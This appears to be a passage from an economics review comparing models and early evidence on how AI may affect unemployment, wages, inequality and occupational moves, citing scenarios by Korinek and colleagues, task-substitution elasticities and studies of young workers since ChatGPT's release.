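| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
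| New tasks for workers per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Value of an hour's search outside one's own group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of the shortage that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The lower search values are judgements. Korinek and colleagues point out that managers and professionals who find work after unemployment leave cognitive occupations only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for sales and office workers. They also expect this move to be harder when many people attempt it at once, much as in Levy Yeyati's model of crowded retraining.

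### An elasticity of 0.5 or 1.34?

Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. Under that assumption, if AI makes contract reviews 10 per cent cheaper, customers want only about 5 per cent more of them, because extra reviews are a poor substitute for other things a business needs. If the reviews are cheaper because AI has made each worker 10 per cent more productive, the employer needs about 5 per cent fewer people for that task.

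Fan's figure of 1.34 measures how readily employers switch between whole occupations when relative pay changes. It can be higher than a measure of switching between tasks because people from different occupations can often do the same task. An employer may let a bookkeeper do some of a clerk's work, even though more bookkeeping cannot replace a missing contract review.

The distinction is less clear than that suggests. The elasticity of 0.5 comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and published estimates range from below one to above one. Since the model treats each group of workers as a bundle of tasks, this elasticity also determines how many cognitive jobs a pay cut saves. A 10 per cent cut in relative pay saves about 5 per cent of them, compared with 13 per cent at Fan's value. A low elasticity is plausible between groups as different as office workers and builders,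 but it means that pay cuts do little to prevent job losses.

### The three scenarios

The table shows the results for the start of 2030. Wages and output are relative to the path they would have followed without AI.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output (GDP) | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual output growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
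| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Of every 100 people in the labour force today, about 60 have cognitive jobs, 36 have other jobs and 4 are unemployed. By 2030, 47 have cognitive jobs, 41 have other jobs and 12 are unemployed. The model's equations imply that if people could switch groups freely, about 46 would have cognitive jobs and 50 would have other jobs. Cognitive occupations have almost finished shrinking by 2030, but other occupations have gained only about a third of the workers they would gain with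 free switching. Most of the rise in unemployment comes from this delay in moving into other occupations.

A measure of absorption would make such an economy look healthier than it is. Cognitive pay falls by 34 per cent relative to other pay, and cognitive employment falls by about 31 per cent relative to other employment. Putting those figures into the clerks' formula with σ = 0.5 gives absorption of about 64 per cent, close to Fan's long-run result. But of the 13 cognitive jobs that disappear, only 5 are matched by new jobs in other occupations, and the other 8 add to unemployment.

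The extreme scenario also shifts income towards owners of capital. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81 per cent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income. The model starts from the conventional labour share of 60 per cent, but Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports a record low of 53 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, so the size of the modelled fall in the labour share is more informative than the level it reaches.

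Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios, which barely diverge before 2028. By their measure, people used AI for about 1.4 per cent of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. That share would have to double every 28 months in the modest scenario, which is close to the recent trend in hours saved, and every nine or ten months in the extreme one.

### How much depends on the speed of pay cuts

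The split between job losses and lower wages depends heavily on how fast pay for cognitive work falls. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with pay falling at four speeds.

| Share of the pay gap left after a year | Cognitive wages | Other wages | Cognitive unemployment | Total unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −42.2% | +70.1% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 50% (main version) | −11.5% | +33.6% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
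| 75% | −2.9% | +25.8% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| 90% | +2.8% | +21.1% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

If pay adjusts at once, almost every cognitive worker has a job, as in Fan's model run to 2030, but earns about two-thirds less than other workers. If pay barely adjusts, a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, and those who keep their jobs lose no pay.

The evidence supports a wide range of speeds for wage adjustment. Pay for people who stay in their jobs suggests that about 90 per cent of the gap would remain after a year, but new hires' pay follows productivity almost one for one. Korinek and colleagues chose 50 per cent, arguing that rigid pay adjusts when a shock is large, visible and permanent. They cite the pay cuts of 2009 and 2020, and the inflation of 2021 to 2023, which reduced real wages by several per cent within two years. This is a reasonable guess, but no episode on record resembles the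 extreme scenario.

Faster pay cuts save jobs but reduce cognitive workers' total earnings. Those earnings (wages multiplied by employment) are about 43 per cent below the no-AI path when pay adjusts at once, and a little over a quarter below it when pay hardly adjusts, because with an elasticity of 0.5 a pay cut costs the group more than it gains from the jobs saved. If the elasticity were 1.34, the group would be better off with flexible pay than with rigid pay. Whether unions and employees should resist pay cuts therefore depends partly on the elasticity, which economists have not estimated precisely.

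### What if capital is scarce?

AI needs computers and data centres to take over tasks. If their supply grows slowly, they become more expensive, and their owners receive gains that would otherwise have raised wages. In the model, each 1 per cent rise in the cost of renting capital increases its supply by 3 per cent and lowers average wages by about two-thirds of 1 per cent.

In the main version of the extreme scenario, average wages would be 9.7 per cent above the no-AI path. They would be 30 per cent above it with unlimited capital at today's cost, but 9.2 per cent below it if the capital stock rose by only 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its cost. In the substantial scenario, the same limit on capital turns a gain of 2.1 per cent into a loss of 1.6 per cent.

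The 3 per cent response is larger than five years of saving at historical rates would produce. Korinek and colleagues justify it by noting that investors around the world finance computing capacity, which takes only a year or two to build. If chips or electricity run short, wages would do worse than in the main results.

### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The typical respondent expected AI to do six of eight tasks as well as a professional by 2030. The tasks ranged from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Respondents expected people to use AI for about 40 per cent of the work it can do, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

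Korinek and colleagues fed each person's survey answers into the model to estimate output and unemployment, which respondents did not forecast themselves. The median results were an 8.6 per cent gain in output and 4.6 per cent unemployment, much like the substantial scenario. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed for these estimates, partly because the survey asked some respondents about 2027 instead of 2030. The middle half of the results for cognitive unemployment runs from 3 to 8 per cent.

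The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Based on the eight tasks, AI will be able to do 71 per cent of cognitive work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, cognitive workers gave a median of 27 per cent. By that estimate, AI could do about 17 per cent of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

### What displaced workers lose

In the model, changing jobs is slow but otherwise painless. Everyone in a group earns the same, and a worker who switches groups earns the new group's wage from the first day. In the extreme scenario, an accountant who loses their job and becomes an electrician therefore earns a third more than they would have without AI.

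In practice, displaced workers do much worse. According to studies that Korinek and colleagues cite, those who find new work earn 10 to 20 per cent less, and the losses fall mainly on people who change occupation. If workers who change occupation in the substantial scenario took such a cut, they would earn 5 to 15 per cent less than they would have without AI, even though pay in their new occupation had risen. Levy Yeyati cites several studies in which the losses last for years, as they did for the telephone operators whom AT&T replaced with switches.

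Some people stop looking for work. Korinek and colleagues assume a fixed labour force, so every laid-off worker keeps searching, but in Levy Yeyati's model many leave for good when adoption is fast. The unemployment rate would then understate the damage, because it doesn't count people who have stopped looking. Policy can affect how many people leave. Levy Yeyati cites evidence that when the United States extended unemployment benefits, fewer people left the labour force, with little effect on how quickly the unemployed found jobs.

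*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) reports, from an index of occupations by Manning and Aguirre, that many of the workers most exposed to AI are relatively well placed to cope with losing a job. But an average for an occupation hides people who have little saved or no one else's income to rely on. A manager with savings can wait eight months for a suitable post, while a call-centre worker may have to take the first job on offer. Sales and office workers leave cognitive work more readily than managers do, but that may be because they need a wage sooner, rather than because they can afford to move.

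Fewer people would face such losses if employers cut jobs by hiring less. Ahn and Carollo of the Federal Reserve Board estimate that large language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that persists in normal business conditions, by about 0.2 percentage points, though they stress that this is very uncertain. The estimated rise came from slower hiring, with little sign of extra layoffs among exposed workers. If new generations replace about 2 per cent of the workforce a year, as Lehr and Restrepo calculate, retirement could account for the whole 3.9 per cent fall in cognitive employment in the substantial scenario, but only about a third of the fall in the extreme one.

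### Two groups and no recession

Fan's model splits the economy in two, which hides most of the differences that matter. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the scenarios, suggests that displaced programmers might become electricians or nurses. Yet the model counts nurses and other health practitioners as cognitive workers, the group that loses jobs. If nursing and teaching hold up better than office work, some displaced people could find work without leaving that group, and unemployment would be lower than in the model. But the model also lets people move freely within each group, although a programmer needs years of training to become a nurse. This pushes its unemployment estimate too low, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

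Some economists who reviewed the draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment. The 34 per cent rise in other wages also depends on robots making little progress with physical work before 2030. Otherwise, displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

The model also leaves out recessions. When people lose their jobs they spend less, and the shops and restaurants they used to visit may lay off staff in turn. This effect could be severe in the extreme scenario, because the gains go to owners of capital, who tend to spend a smaller share of extra income than workers do. Spending on data centres, which the model also omits, creates construction and engineering jobs while AI spreads. A surge of investment could hide job losses for a few years, then make them worse if it ended while displaced workers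 were still looking for jobs.

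## Would AI widen or narrow wage differences?

The cognitive group in Korinek and colleagues' model includes chief executives as well as call-centre staff, so a fall in its average pay could make wages either more or less equal. Economists who model occupations and workers in more detail disagree about the outcome. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate that AI would cut the ratio of high to low wages by about a quarter. Hosseini and Lichtinger calculate that it would widen wage gaps between occupations.

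Researchers disagree partly because they measure different kinds of inequality. Inequality between occupations is the gap between, say, the average manager and the average clerk. Inequality within an occupation is the gap between the best-paid and worst-paid clerks. There is also a gap between people who earn income from work and people who earn it from capital, such as shares in AI companies. AI could narrow one of these gaps while widening another.

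The rest of the disagreement comes from the models' different assumptions about what AI can do to a task, how readily workers move, and how much more customers buy when work becomes cheaper.

### When AI makes a task easier

In Fan's model, AI takes tasks away from workers. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI can also speed up a task for everyone who does it (augmentation) and lower the skill the task requires (simplification). Simplification helps only people who lacked the skill.

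They rate workers' skills and the skills each task requires on O*NET's scale from 1 to 7. A worker who falls one point short of a requirement is about 4 per cent less productive at the task. The penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, so a worker two points short is 16 per cent less productive.

Suppose that reviewing a contract requires a verbal skill of 5, and one clerk has a skill of 5 and another 3. If an AI assistant lowers the requirement to 4, the weaker clerk's output rises by 14 per cent while the stronger clerk's does not change, and the gap between their wages narrows. People in other occupations who were too slow at this work can now compete for it, which holds down pay in an occupation that used to be hard to enter.

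In the model, simplifying tasks also reduces how much workers learn, because they learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their current ability. In the central scenario, the average verbal skill falls from 3.58 to 3.34, the largest drop among the five skills.

### Estimating skills from one generation's careers

Althoff and Reichardt use people's skills to predict how they would perform in occupations they have never tried. The skills data come from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79), which has followed the same group of Americans since that year. Participants took the aptitude test that the US armed forces give to recruits, which measures manual, mathematical, technical and verbal skills. Their answers about sociability and self-esteem provide a rough measure of social skills.

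Althoff and Reichardt asked language models to rate how much of each skill 19,530 tasks require. They then proceeded in four steps:

1. They converted each person's test ranking into a starting level on the seven-point scale.
2. They updated those levels year by year, using the tasks in the jobs the person held from age 25 onwards.
3. They compared wages with skills and shortfalls to estimate what each skill is worth and how much a shortfall costs. This step includes a correction for people choosing occupations in which they do unusually well.
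4. They chose the remaining values, such as the cost of changing occupation, to fit everyone's wages and the occupations of workers at the end of their careers. These workers no longer choose a job for what it will teach them, so their choices are much easier to model.

The model reproduces how people with different skills sort into occupations, and how many stay in the same occupation each year (86 per cent, against 90 per cent in official data). It is fairly good at predicting moves between broad groups of occupations but poor at predicting moves between detailed ones, where the correlation with actual moves is only 0.20. It also starts with too little wage inequality, as a worker at the 90th percentile earns 2.96 times as much as one at the 10th, compared with 4.01 times in the survey. Althoff and Reichardt suggest that differences by region, race and sex explain part of this gap. The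 model cannot show how AI would change those differences.

### A narrower gap, with or without a general pay rise

Althoff and Reichardt borrow their slow, moderate and rapid scenarios from Karger and colleagues' forecasting study. In the moderate scenario, language models are used to estimate that AI can fully automate 22 per cent of tasks and saves workers about a quarter of their time on average. The 90–10 ratio, which divides the wage at the 90th percentile by the wage at the 10th, falls by 24 per cent, from 2.96 to about 2.25. It falls by 13 per cent in the slow scenario and 33 per cent in the rapid one.

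Average wages rise by 28 per cent in the moderate scenario. Augmentation adds 22 per cent and automation 8 per cent, while simplification subtracts 3 per cent because people learn less. Wage differences narrow only because of simplification; without it, the 90–10 ratio would rise slightly.

These figures compare two economies that have finished adjusting, so they are not forecasts for 2030. Althoff and Reichardt compare the 28 per cent with economists' forecasts of growth by 2050.

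When Althoff and Reichardt account for barriers to adopting AI, the average wage gain shrinks to only 0.3 per cent, and the 90–10 ratio falls by 15 per cent instead of 24. Workers with less education were slower to take up generative AI, and the paper uses 2024 survey data to infer how much output these barriers take away. It estimates the loss at 28 per cent for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly and 22 per cent for the quickest. If AI would otherwise make a worker 40 per cent more productive, a slow learner ends up less than 1 per cent ahead and a quick learner 9 per cent ahead.

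The 0.3 per cent estimate is probably too low for the long run. The model applies the cost for as long as a worker uses AI, although much of it, such as learning the software, arises only once. The estimate also dates from a time when fewer people used AI at work. The fall in inequality is less sensitive to the cost, and halving or doubling the difference in costs between slow and quick learners changes the results little.

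A second assumption, about how strongly workers respond to pay, is more doubtful. If carers' pay rose by 10 per cent for one year, Althoff and Reichardt's estimates imply that about six times as many clerks would become carers, while in Fan's model only about 1 per cent more would. The extra moves that Fan allows between similar occupations would close only a small part of this gap. Althoff and Reichardt infer the response largely from which occupations older workers are in. Fan infers it from how yearly moves change when pay does, which is closer to what matters here. If Fan is right, the adjustment would take much longer than Althoff and Reichardt calculate, and their estimate that current workers gain the equivalent of a 15 to 45 per cent pay rise for life is too optimistic.

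There is some evidence that AI has begun to simplify jobs. Althoff and Reichardt measured how much specialised vocabulary appears in American job advertisements. Until 2022, occupations that they expected AI to simplify followed the same trend as others. By early 2026, the use of specialised vocabulary in advertisements for those occupations had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of expected simplification. Employers may be asking for less expertise, but many also now write advertisements with AI, which could change the vocabulary without changing the job.

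### When the top is hard to reach

Hosseini and Lichtinger also let AI make occupations easier to enter, but find that inequality between occupations rises. In their main model, each occupation requires a minimum level of expertise, measured in months of training. Workers who meet the minimum are all equally productive in that occupation, and workers who fall short cannot do the job.

Researchers asked a language model, GPT-5.2, to rate the expertise that each task requires with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, 79 per cent of high-expertise tasks dropped one level. Such changes would make an additional 11 per cent of the workforce eligible for the average occupation.

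How many people become eligible for an occupation depends on how many were just below the old minimum. The share of workers who become eligible rises with expertise for most occupations but drops sharply in the most demanding tenth, because few workers are close to qualifying. Even if a surgeon's job became much easier, almost no one else would qualify for it. Time savings keep rising with expertise, even in the most demanding tenth.

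A rough version of their formula for an occupation's wage is:

wage change ≈ [(σ − 1) × time saved − growth in workers from new entry] ÷ (σ + ε)

Here σ is the demand elasticity, as in Fan's model, and ε measures how strongly the supply of workers to an occupation responds to its wage. AI saves about 17 per cent of working time in the average occupation. With σ = 1.34, the wage in that occupation rises only if newly qualified people add less than about 6 per cent to its workforce. With σ = 4, the value Autor and Thompson use, the limit is about 50 per cent. A high σ therefore favours occupations with large time savings, which are mostly well paid.

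When AI both saves time and lowers entry barriers, pay rises at the bottom because some workers leave for better jobs, which makes those who stay scarcer. Pay rises sharply at the top, where time savings are large and few new workers enter. Occupations in the upper middle also have large time savings, but competition from new entrants removes much of the pay gain. Overall, inequality between occupations increases. Lower entry barriers alone would reduce it by about 9 per cent in the long run, with about 80 per cent of that reduction occurring within nine years.

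Their measure also shows why exposure is a poor guide to competition for jobs. About 30 per cent of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers are exposed to automation. For teaching assistants, AI takes over demanding tasks such as grading, and nearly 30 per cent of the workforce becomes eligible for the job. For aerospace engineers, it takes over record-keeping and documentation but leaves the difficult work, so almost nobody becomes eligible.

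Hosseini and Lichtinger's results differ from Althoff and Reichardt's for two main reasons. Hosseini and Lichtinger assume a strict minimum skill level, which protects the best-paid occupations, whereas Althoff and Reichardt assume a gradual penalty, which lets every underqualified worker gain a little. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model also gives everyone in an occupation the same wage, so it leaves out weaker workers catching up with stronger colleagues, which is part of the narrowing that Althoff and Reichardt find. Both results could be right if AI narrowed pay gaps within occupations while widening those between them.

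Hosseini and Lichtinger's main results also exclude the displacement of workers by AI. When they add displacement, its effect ranges from a large increase in inequality to a decrease, depending on values that nobody has measured well.

### Replacing workers or assisting them

Carpena and Galle concentrate on displacement. In their model, each occupation combines workers and AI to produce something, and better AI makes that output cheaper. In the simplest version, the effect on wages is:

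relative wage change = (σ − ψ) ÷ (σ + κ − 1) × relative change in cost

The symbols differ from Fan's:

- σ (sigma) measures how easily employers can replace workers with AI within an occupation.
- ψ (psi) measures how strongly customers shift towards an occupation's output when it becomes cheaper. It plays the role of Fan's σ, and Carpena and Galle also set it at 1.34.
- κ (kappa) measures how strongly workers move between occupations when relative wages change. It is always above 1, and wage gaps are largest when it is close to 1.

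Cost here means the cost of producing the occupation's output, including wages and AI. Relative pay falls if σ is greater than ψ, because employers replace workers faster than customers increase their orders, and rises if ψ is greater.

Suppose AI makes clerks' output 10 per cent cheaper relative to carers'. With σ = 1.95 and κ = 2.9, the multiplier is 0.61/3.85, or 0.16, and clerks' relative wage falls by 1.6 per cent. Customers spend 3.4 per cent more on clerical work, but clerks' share of that spending drops by 8 per cent. Clerks' total earnings and their number therefore both fall by about 4.6 per cent relative to carers'.

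| How easily AI replaces clerks (σ) | Change in clerks' relative wage |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.6% |
| 1.34 | 0 |
| 1.95 | −1.6% |
| 3 | −3.4% |

Even with σ = 3, the highest value Carpena and Galle consider plausible, the wage gap is small because many clerks leave.

Carpena and Galle apply a fuller version of the model to nine broad occupations. In this version, people move more easily between similar jobs, and the young move more readily than the old. No one has estimated σ for language models, so they use records of whether people ask Claude to do a task for them or to help with it. To estimate the productivity gain, they start with an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 worked 25 per cent faster, and scale that gain by each occupation's exposure.

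Real wages rise in every occupation. The smallest increases are 3.5 per cent for scientific technicians and 3.6 per cent for administrative workers, while mechanics and transport workers gain 4.8 per cent. Employment changes more than relative pay does. Technicians' share of employment falls by 2.5 per cent, and the share of mechanics and transport workers rises by almost 1.5 per cent.

An extended version adds unemployment and working hours. Total real income from work rises by 8.8 per cent, about half of it from higher hourly earnings and the rest from more people working and longer hours. People who did not finish high school gain 9.3 per cent and people with postgraduate degrees 8.6 per cent. The ratio of postgraduates' income to that of people who did not finish high school therefore falls by less than 1 per cent, a far smaller change than in Althoff and Reichardt's model.

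These results are mild largely because of the assumptions. The shock comes from a 2023 experiment with a model far weaker than today's, and it is much smaller than the one in Fan's scenario. Grouping workers into nine broad occupations also hides most of the variation in exposure. The calculation compares the economy before and after all adjustment, so it omits the years in between, when Fan finds the largest relative losses.

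### Winners and losers in the same job

Most of these models treat an occupation's pay as the main outcome. Freund and Mann (2025) argue in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* that this can be misleading, because automating some of a job's tasks changes who is good at it.

Suppose that clerks spend half their time on records and half on customers. Ana produces $30 an hour on records and $20 on customers, and Ben produces the reverse, so both earn $25. AI then takes over the records, leaving clerks to spend all their time on customers. Ben now earns $30. Ana would earn $20, so she leaves for a shop that pays $22. Cara, a carer who earns $24 an hour, is very bad at records but would produce $32 with customers, so she becomes a clerk.

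The clerks' average pay has risen from $25 to $31, although Ana's has fallen by 12 per cent. Freund and Mann find that in exposed office jobs, workers who specialised in processing information leave and lose pay, those who are better with customers or at coordinating work stay and gain, and people who move in from other occupations gain the most.

Freund and Mann also use the NLSY79, but infer skills from wages instead of tests. For example, economists and software engineers both write code, but economists also write reports. If someone has worked as both, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code, and how much their pay differs as an economist indicates how well they write. Freund and Mann apply this reasoning to 38 kinds of task. They find that people differ more in the skills that language models replace than in those that industrial robots replace, so occupational averages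 should be a worse guide to the effects of AI than they were to the effects of robots.

Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed to isolate the effect of changing tasks. If prices could adjust, new arrivals such as Cara would push Ben's pay down, as in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model. Freund and Mann's results are therefore more reliable on who gains and who loses than on the size of the gains.

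### Specialists and generalists

Koca (2025), in *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, reaches a related conclusion using German employment records for 1998 to 2021. Koca sorts workers into four types by how their pay varies between occupations and simulates the effect of language models. In the simulation, wages rise overall, but generalists, who do about equally well in many occupations, gain relative to specialists. Specialists benefit less when demand shifts because they would lose their advantage by changing occupation.

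This finding is tentative because Koca sorts the whole workforce into only four types. Koca also measures the strengths of three types relative to the first, so who counts as a specialist depends partly on the choice of benchmark.

In Koca's simulation, the largest movement of workers is out of manufacturing and construction and into business, law and administration, the group most exposed to AI. In Fan's model, workers would move the other way. The results differ because Koca's model assumes that AI does its tasks at no cost and that workers spend the time saved on the rest of the job, so each worker's output doubles if AI does half of the tasks.

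Whether that helps the workers depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If demand has an elasticity of 1.34 and the number of workers stays the same, doubling output lowers its price by about 40 per cent, and each worker earns 19 per cent more. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price falls by 75 per cent and pay halves. Koca assumes that customers readily substitute one occupation's output for another's. A Danish study by Valerie Smeets, Lin Tian and Sharon Traiberman assumes that they hardly substitute between sectors, and finds that lower-income workers end up worse off in absolute terms. Koca thinks this assumption probably explains why the two studies' results differ.

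### The models side by side

| Model | Who moves | What AI does to tasks | Is the overall gain in output counted? | Result for wage differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | Workers, slowly and mostly to similar occupations | Takes them over | No | Pay in exposed, mostly cognitive occupations falls relative to the rest |
| Althoff and Reichardt | Workers, readily, with skills that change on the job | Takes them over, speeds them up and makes them easier | Yes | 90–10 ratio falls by 24%, or 15% with adoption costs |
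| Carpena and Galle | Workers, the young more readily than the old | Replaces or assists workers, depending on the occupation | Yes | Narrow slightly between education groups |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Newly qualified workers, into better-paid occupations | Speeds them up and lowers the expertise required | Only as differences between occupations | Widen between occupations |
| Freund and Mann | People whose skills fit the changed job better or worse | Takes some over, so the others fill the day | No, prices are fixed | Gains and losses within the same occupation |
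| Koca | Generalists more readily than specialists | Takes them over at no cost, leaving more time for the rest | Yes | Generalists gain relative to specialists |

None of the results in the last column includes income from capital. Althoff and Reichardt's own formula implies that in an occupation where AI takes over 22 per cent of the tasks and does them 27 per cent more cheaply than people, about a fifth of the revenue would go to the owners of the AI instead of to workers. In Koca's model, AI is free, so its owners earn nothing. In Carpena and Galle's, firms can always produce more machines at a constant cost, so nobody profits from their scarcity.

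Wealthy households own most capital, so total incomes could become less equal while wages become more equal. The shift could be large, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where labour's share of income falls sharply. Althoff and Reichardt mention that cheap AI may work against this by helping small businesses compete with large ones.

### What data could settle

Some of these disagreements are about quantities that economists can measure, such as how strongly customers respond to lower prices. If the price of translations halves and total spending on them rises, the demand elasticity is above one. If spending falls, it is below one, and productivity gains of the kind in Koca's model would lower translators' pay. Economists could estimate the elasticity directly from prices and spending for services that AI has already made cheaper, although a result for translation need not hold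 for accounting.

Records of job moves could show whether workers respond to pay as weakly as Fan estimates or as strongly as Althoff and Reichardt estimate. Their estimates are so far apart that even a rough one from an occupation suddenly affected by AI would help.

It is hard to tell whether AI is reducing demand for workers or making their jobs easier to enter. If it is making jobs easier to enter, pay and employment should move in opposite directions, as they did for Autor and Thompson's two kinds of clerk. Althoff and Reichardt point to American radiologists, whose numbers grew by 23 per cent between 2016 and 2024, compared with 10 per cent for all workers, while their pay grew more slowly than average. Their model predicts this pattern, but it is weak evidence that AI made the job easier to enter, because people without medical training cannot become radiologists however easy AI makes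 the work. Growing demand for scans, combined with pay that is slow to adjust, could produce the same pattern.

Average pay would be misleading here, as it was for automation. In Carpena and Galle's model, the least productive clerks leave when clerical pay falls, so the average earnings of those who remain do not change relative to other occupations. Researchers therefore need to follow individuals to separate the explanations, ideally with measures of their skills from before they used AI, as the NLSY79 provides for an older generation.

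Althoff and Reichardt estimate that inequality would fall by 13 per cent in their slow scenario and by 33 per cent in their rapid one. The size of the fall therefore depends on how capable AI becomes, which better data on today's workers would not settle. Language models rated what AI could do in each scenario.

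## What has happened to jobs and wages since 2022?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists now have about four years of labour-market data since its release. Models differ in their predictions for this period. In Fan's model, pay adjusts freely and people change occupations slowly, so relative pay in exposed occupations should fall first, followed by employment. If employers are slow to cut pay, as Korinek and colleagues assume, employment should fall while pay barely changes. If AI mainly makes occupations easier to enter, those occupations should gain workers and their pay should fall. Because exposed occupations use similar skills, people who leave one should often have to choose between another exposed occupation and work that suits them less.

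### Fewer jobs for Americans in their early twenties

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. It follows a fixed set of these firms, which together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

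Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers have seen no comparable decline, and among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

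The two most exposed groups of occupations provided 57 per cent of jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds in 2022, so job losses there amounted to about 6 per cent of the age group's employment. Growth in less exposed occupations offset about two-thirds of that, leaving young workers' total employment about 2 per cent lower. Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

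Employers adjusted by hiring less. Since 2022, hiring and departures have slowed at every age, and young people in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Ahn and Carollo find the same pattern in official US surveys.

When firms cut jobs by hiring less, a small fall in demand for labour can cause a large fall in the number of young workers. Suppose a firm needs 2 per cent less labour, which is about the share of hours that workers say AI saves them, and people in their early twenties hold a tenth of its jobs. If the firm makes the whole cut by hiring fewer of them, their number falls by 20 per cent. A gap of 19 per cent could therefore arise without AI taking over a fifth of anyone's work. This calculation shows that an effect of that size is possible, but it does not show that AI caused the gap.

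Better evidence of a link with AI comes from records of what people ask Claude to do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate requests to carry out a task from requests for help with it. In occupations where requests to carry out tasks were one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Requests for help had no clear relation to young people's employment and were associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. A general slowdown in office hiring would not obviously produce that difference. However, conversation records are only a rough guide to how much an occupation uses AI.

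The most recent data are more mixed. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), which uses the company's own workforce data, put the gap in job advertisements between the most and least exposed occupations at 29 per cent in September 2026, down from 40 per cent in July. Ahn and Carollo also see signs of recovery in how quickly exposed workers find jobs. Because the Revelio gap moved by 11 points in two months, it is a poor basis for inferring a trend in either direction.

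### Pay has changed much less

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations at every age. Average pay in an occupation rises automatically if firms stop hiring beginners, so the researchers also looked at two narrower groups. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Among young people starting a new job, pay had no obvious relation to exposure. Base pay excludes bonuses, commission and shares, which matter most in the highly paid exposed occupations, so some pay cuts could be missing from the data.

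These figures fit slow-moving pay much better than Fan's account, in which wages should take most of an early shock. They also show that the absorption formula can mislead badly when pay is rigid, because it counts applicants whom employers turn away as if they had chosen to move. A 19 per cent fall in relative employment is 21 log points. With no change in relative pay and σ = 1.34, the formula gives a shock worth 16 per cent of wages and absorption of 100 per cent.

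Some of those applicants take worse jobs in other occupations, so comparing pay within exposed occupations misses their lost earnings. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates from the degree subjects most exposed to AI started out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower, partly because they went into lower-paying sectors. The young women who could no longer become telephone operators also ended up in lower-paid work.

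*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, finds the reverse, with lower pay and unchanged employment. It compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and reports a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in those where people use Claude heavily. It estimates the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Top earners had no detectable loss, while the lowest-paid quarter lost 10.7 per cent and service workers lost 24.3 per cent.

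The last figure is hard to attribute to AI, which so far saves little working time. After the pandemic, low-paid Americans in jobs that AI cannot do, such as restaurant work, got unusually large pay rises, which may have made exposed low-paid jobs look worse by comparison. Ahn and Carollo's results suggest a milder change. Before 2022, pay grew faster in exposed occupations than elsewhere, but that advantage has since shrunk markedly.

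### Do the firms that use AI cut more jobs?

If AI explains the lost entry-level jobs, they should be disappearing mainly from firms that use it. ADP's records do not show which firms use AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare states. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19 per cent, in the states where people use Claude most. Those states differ from the rest in many other ways, including how much they depend on technology companies.

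Danish data allow a much closer test. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. The late-2024 round covered 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records and compared the pay and hours of chatbot users and non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

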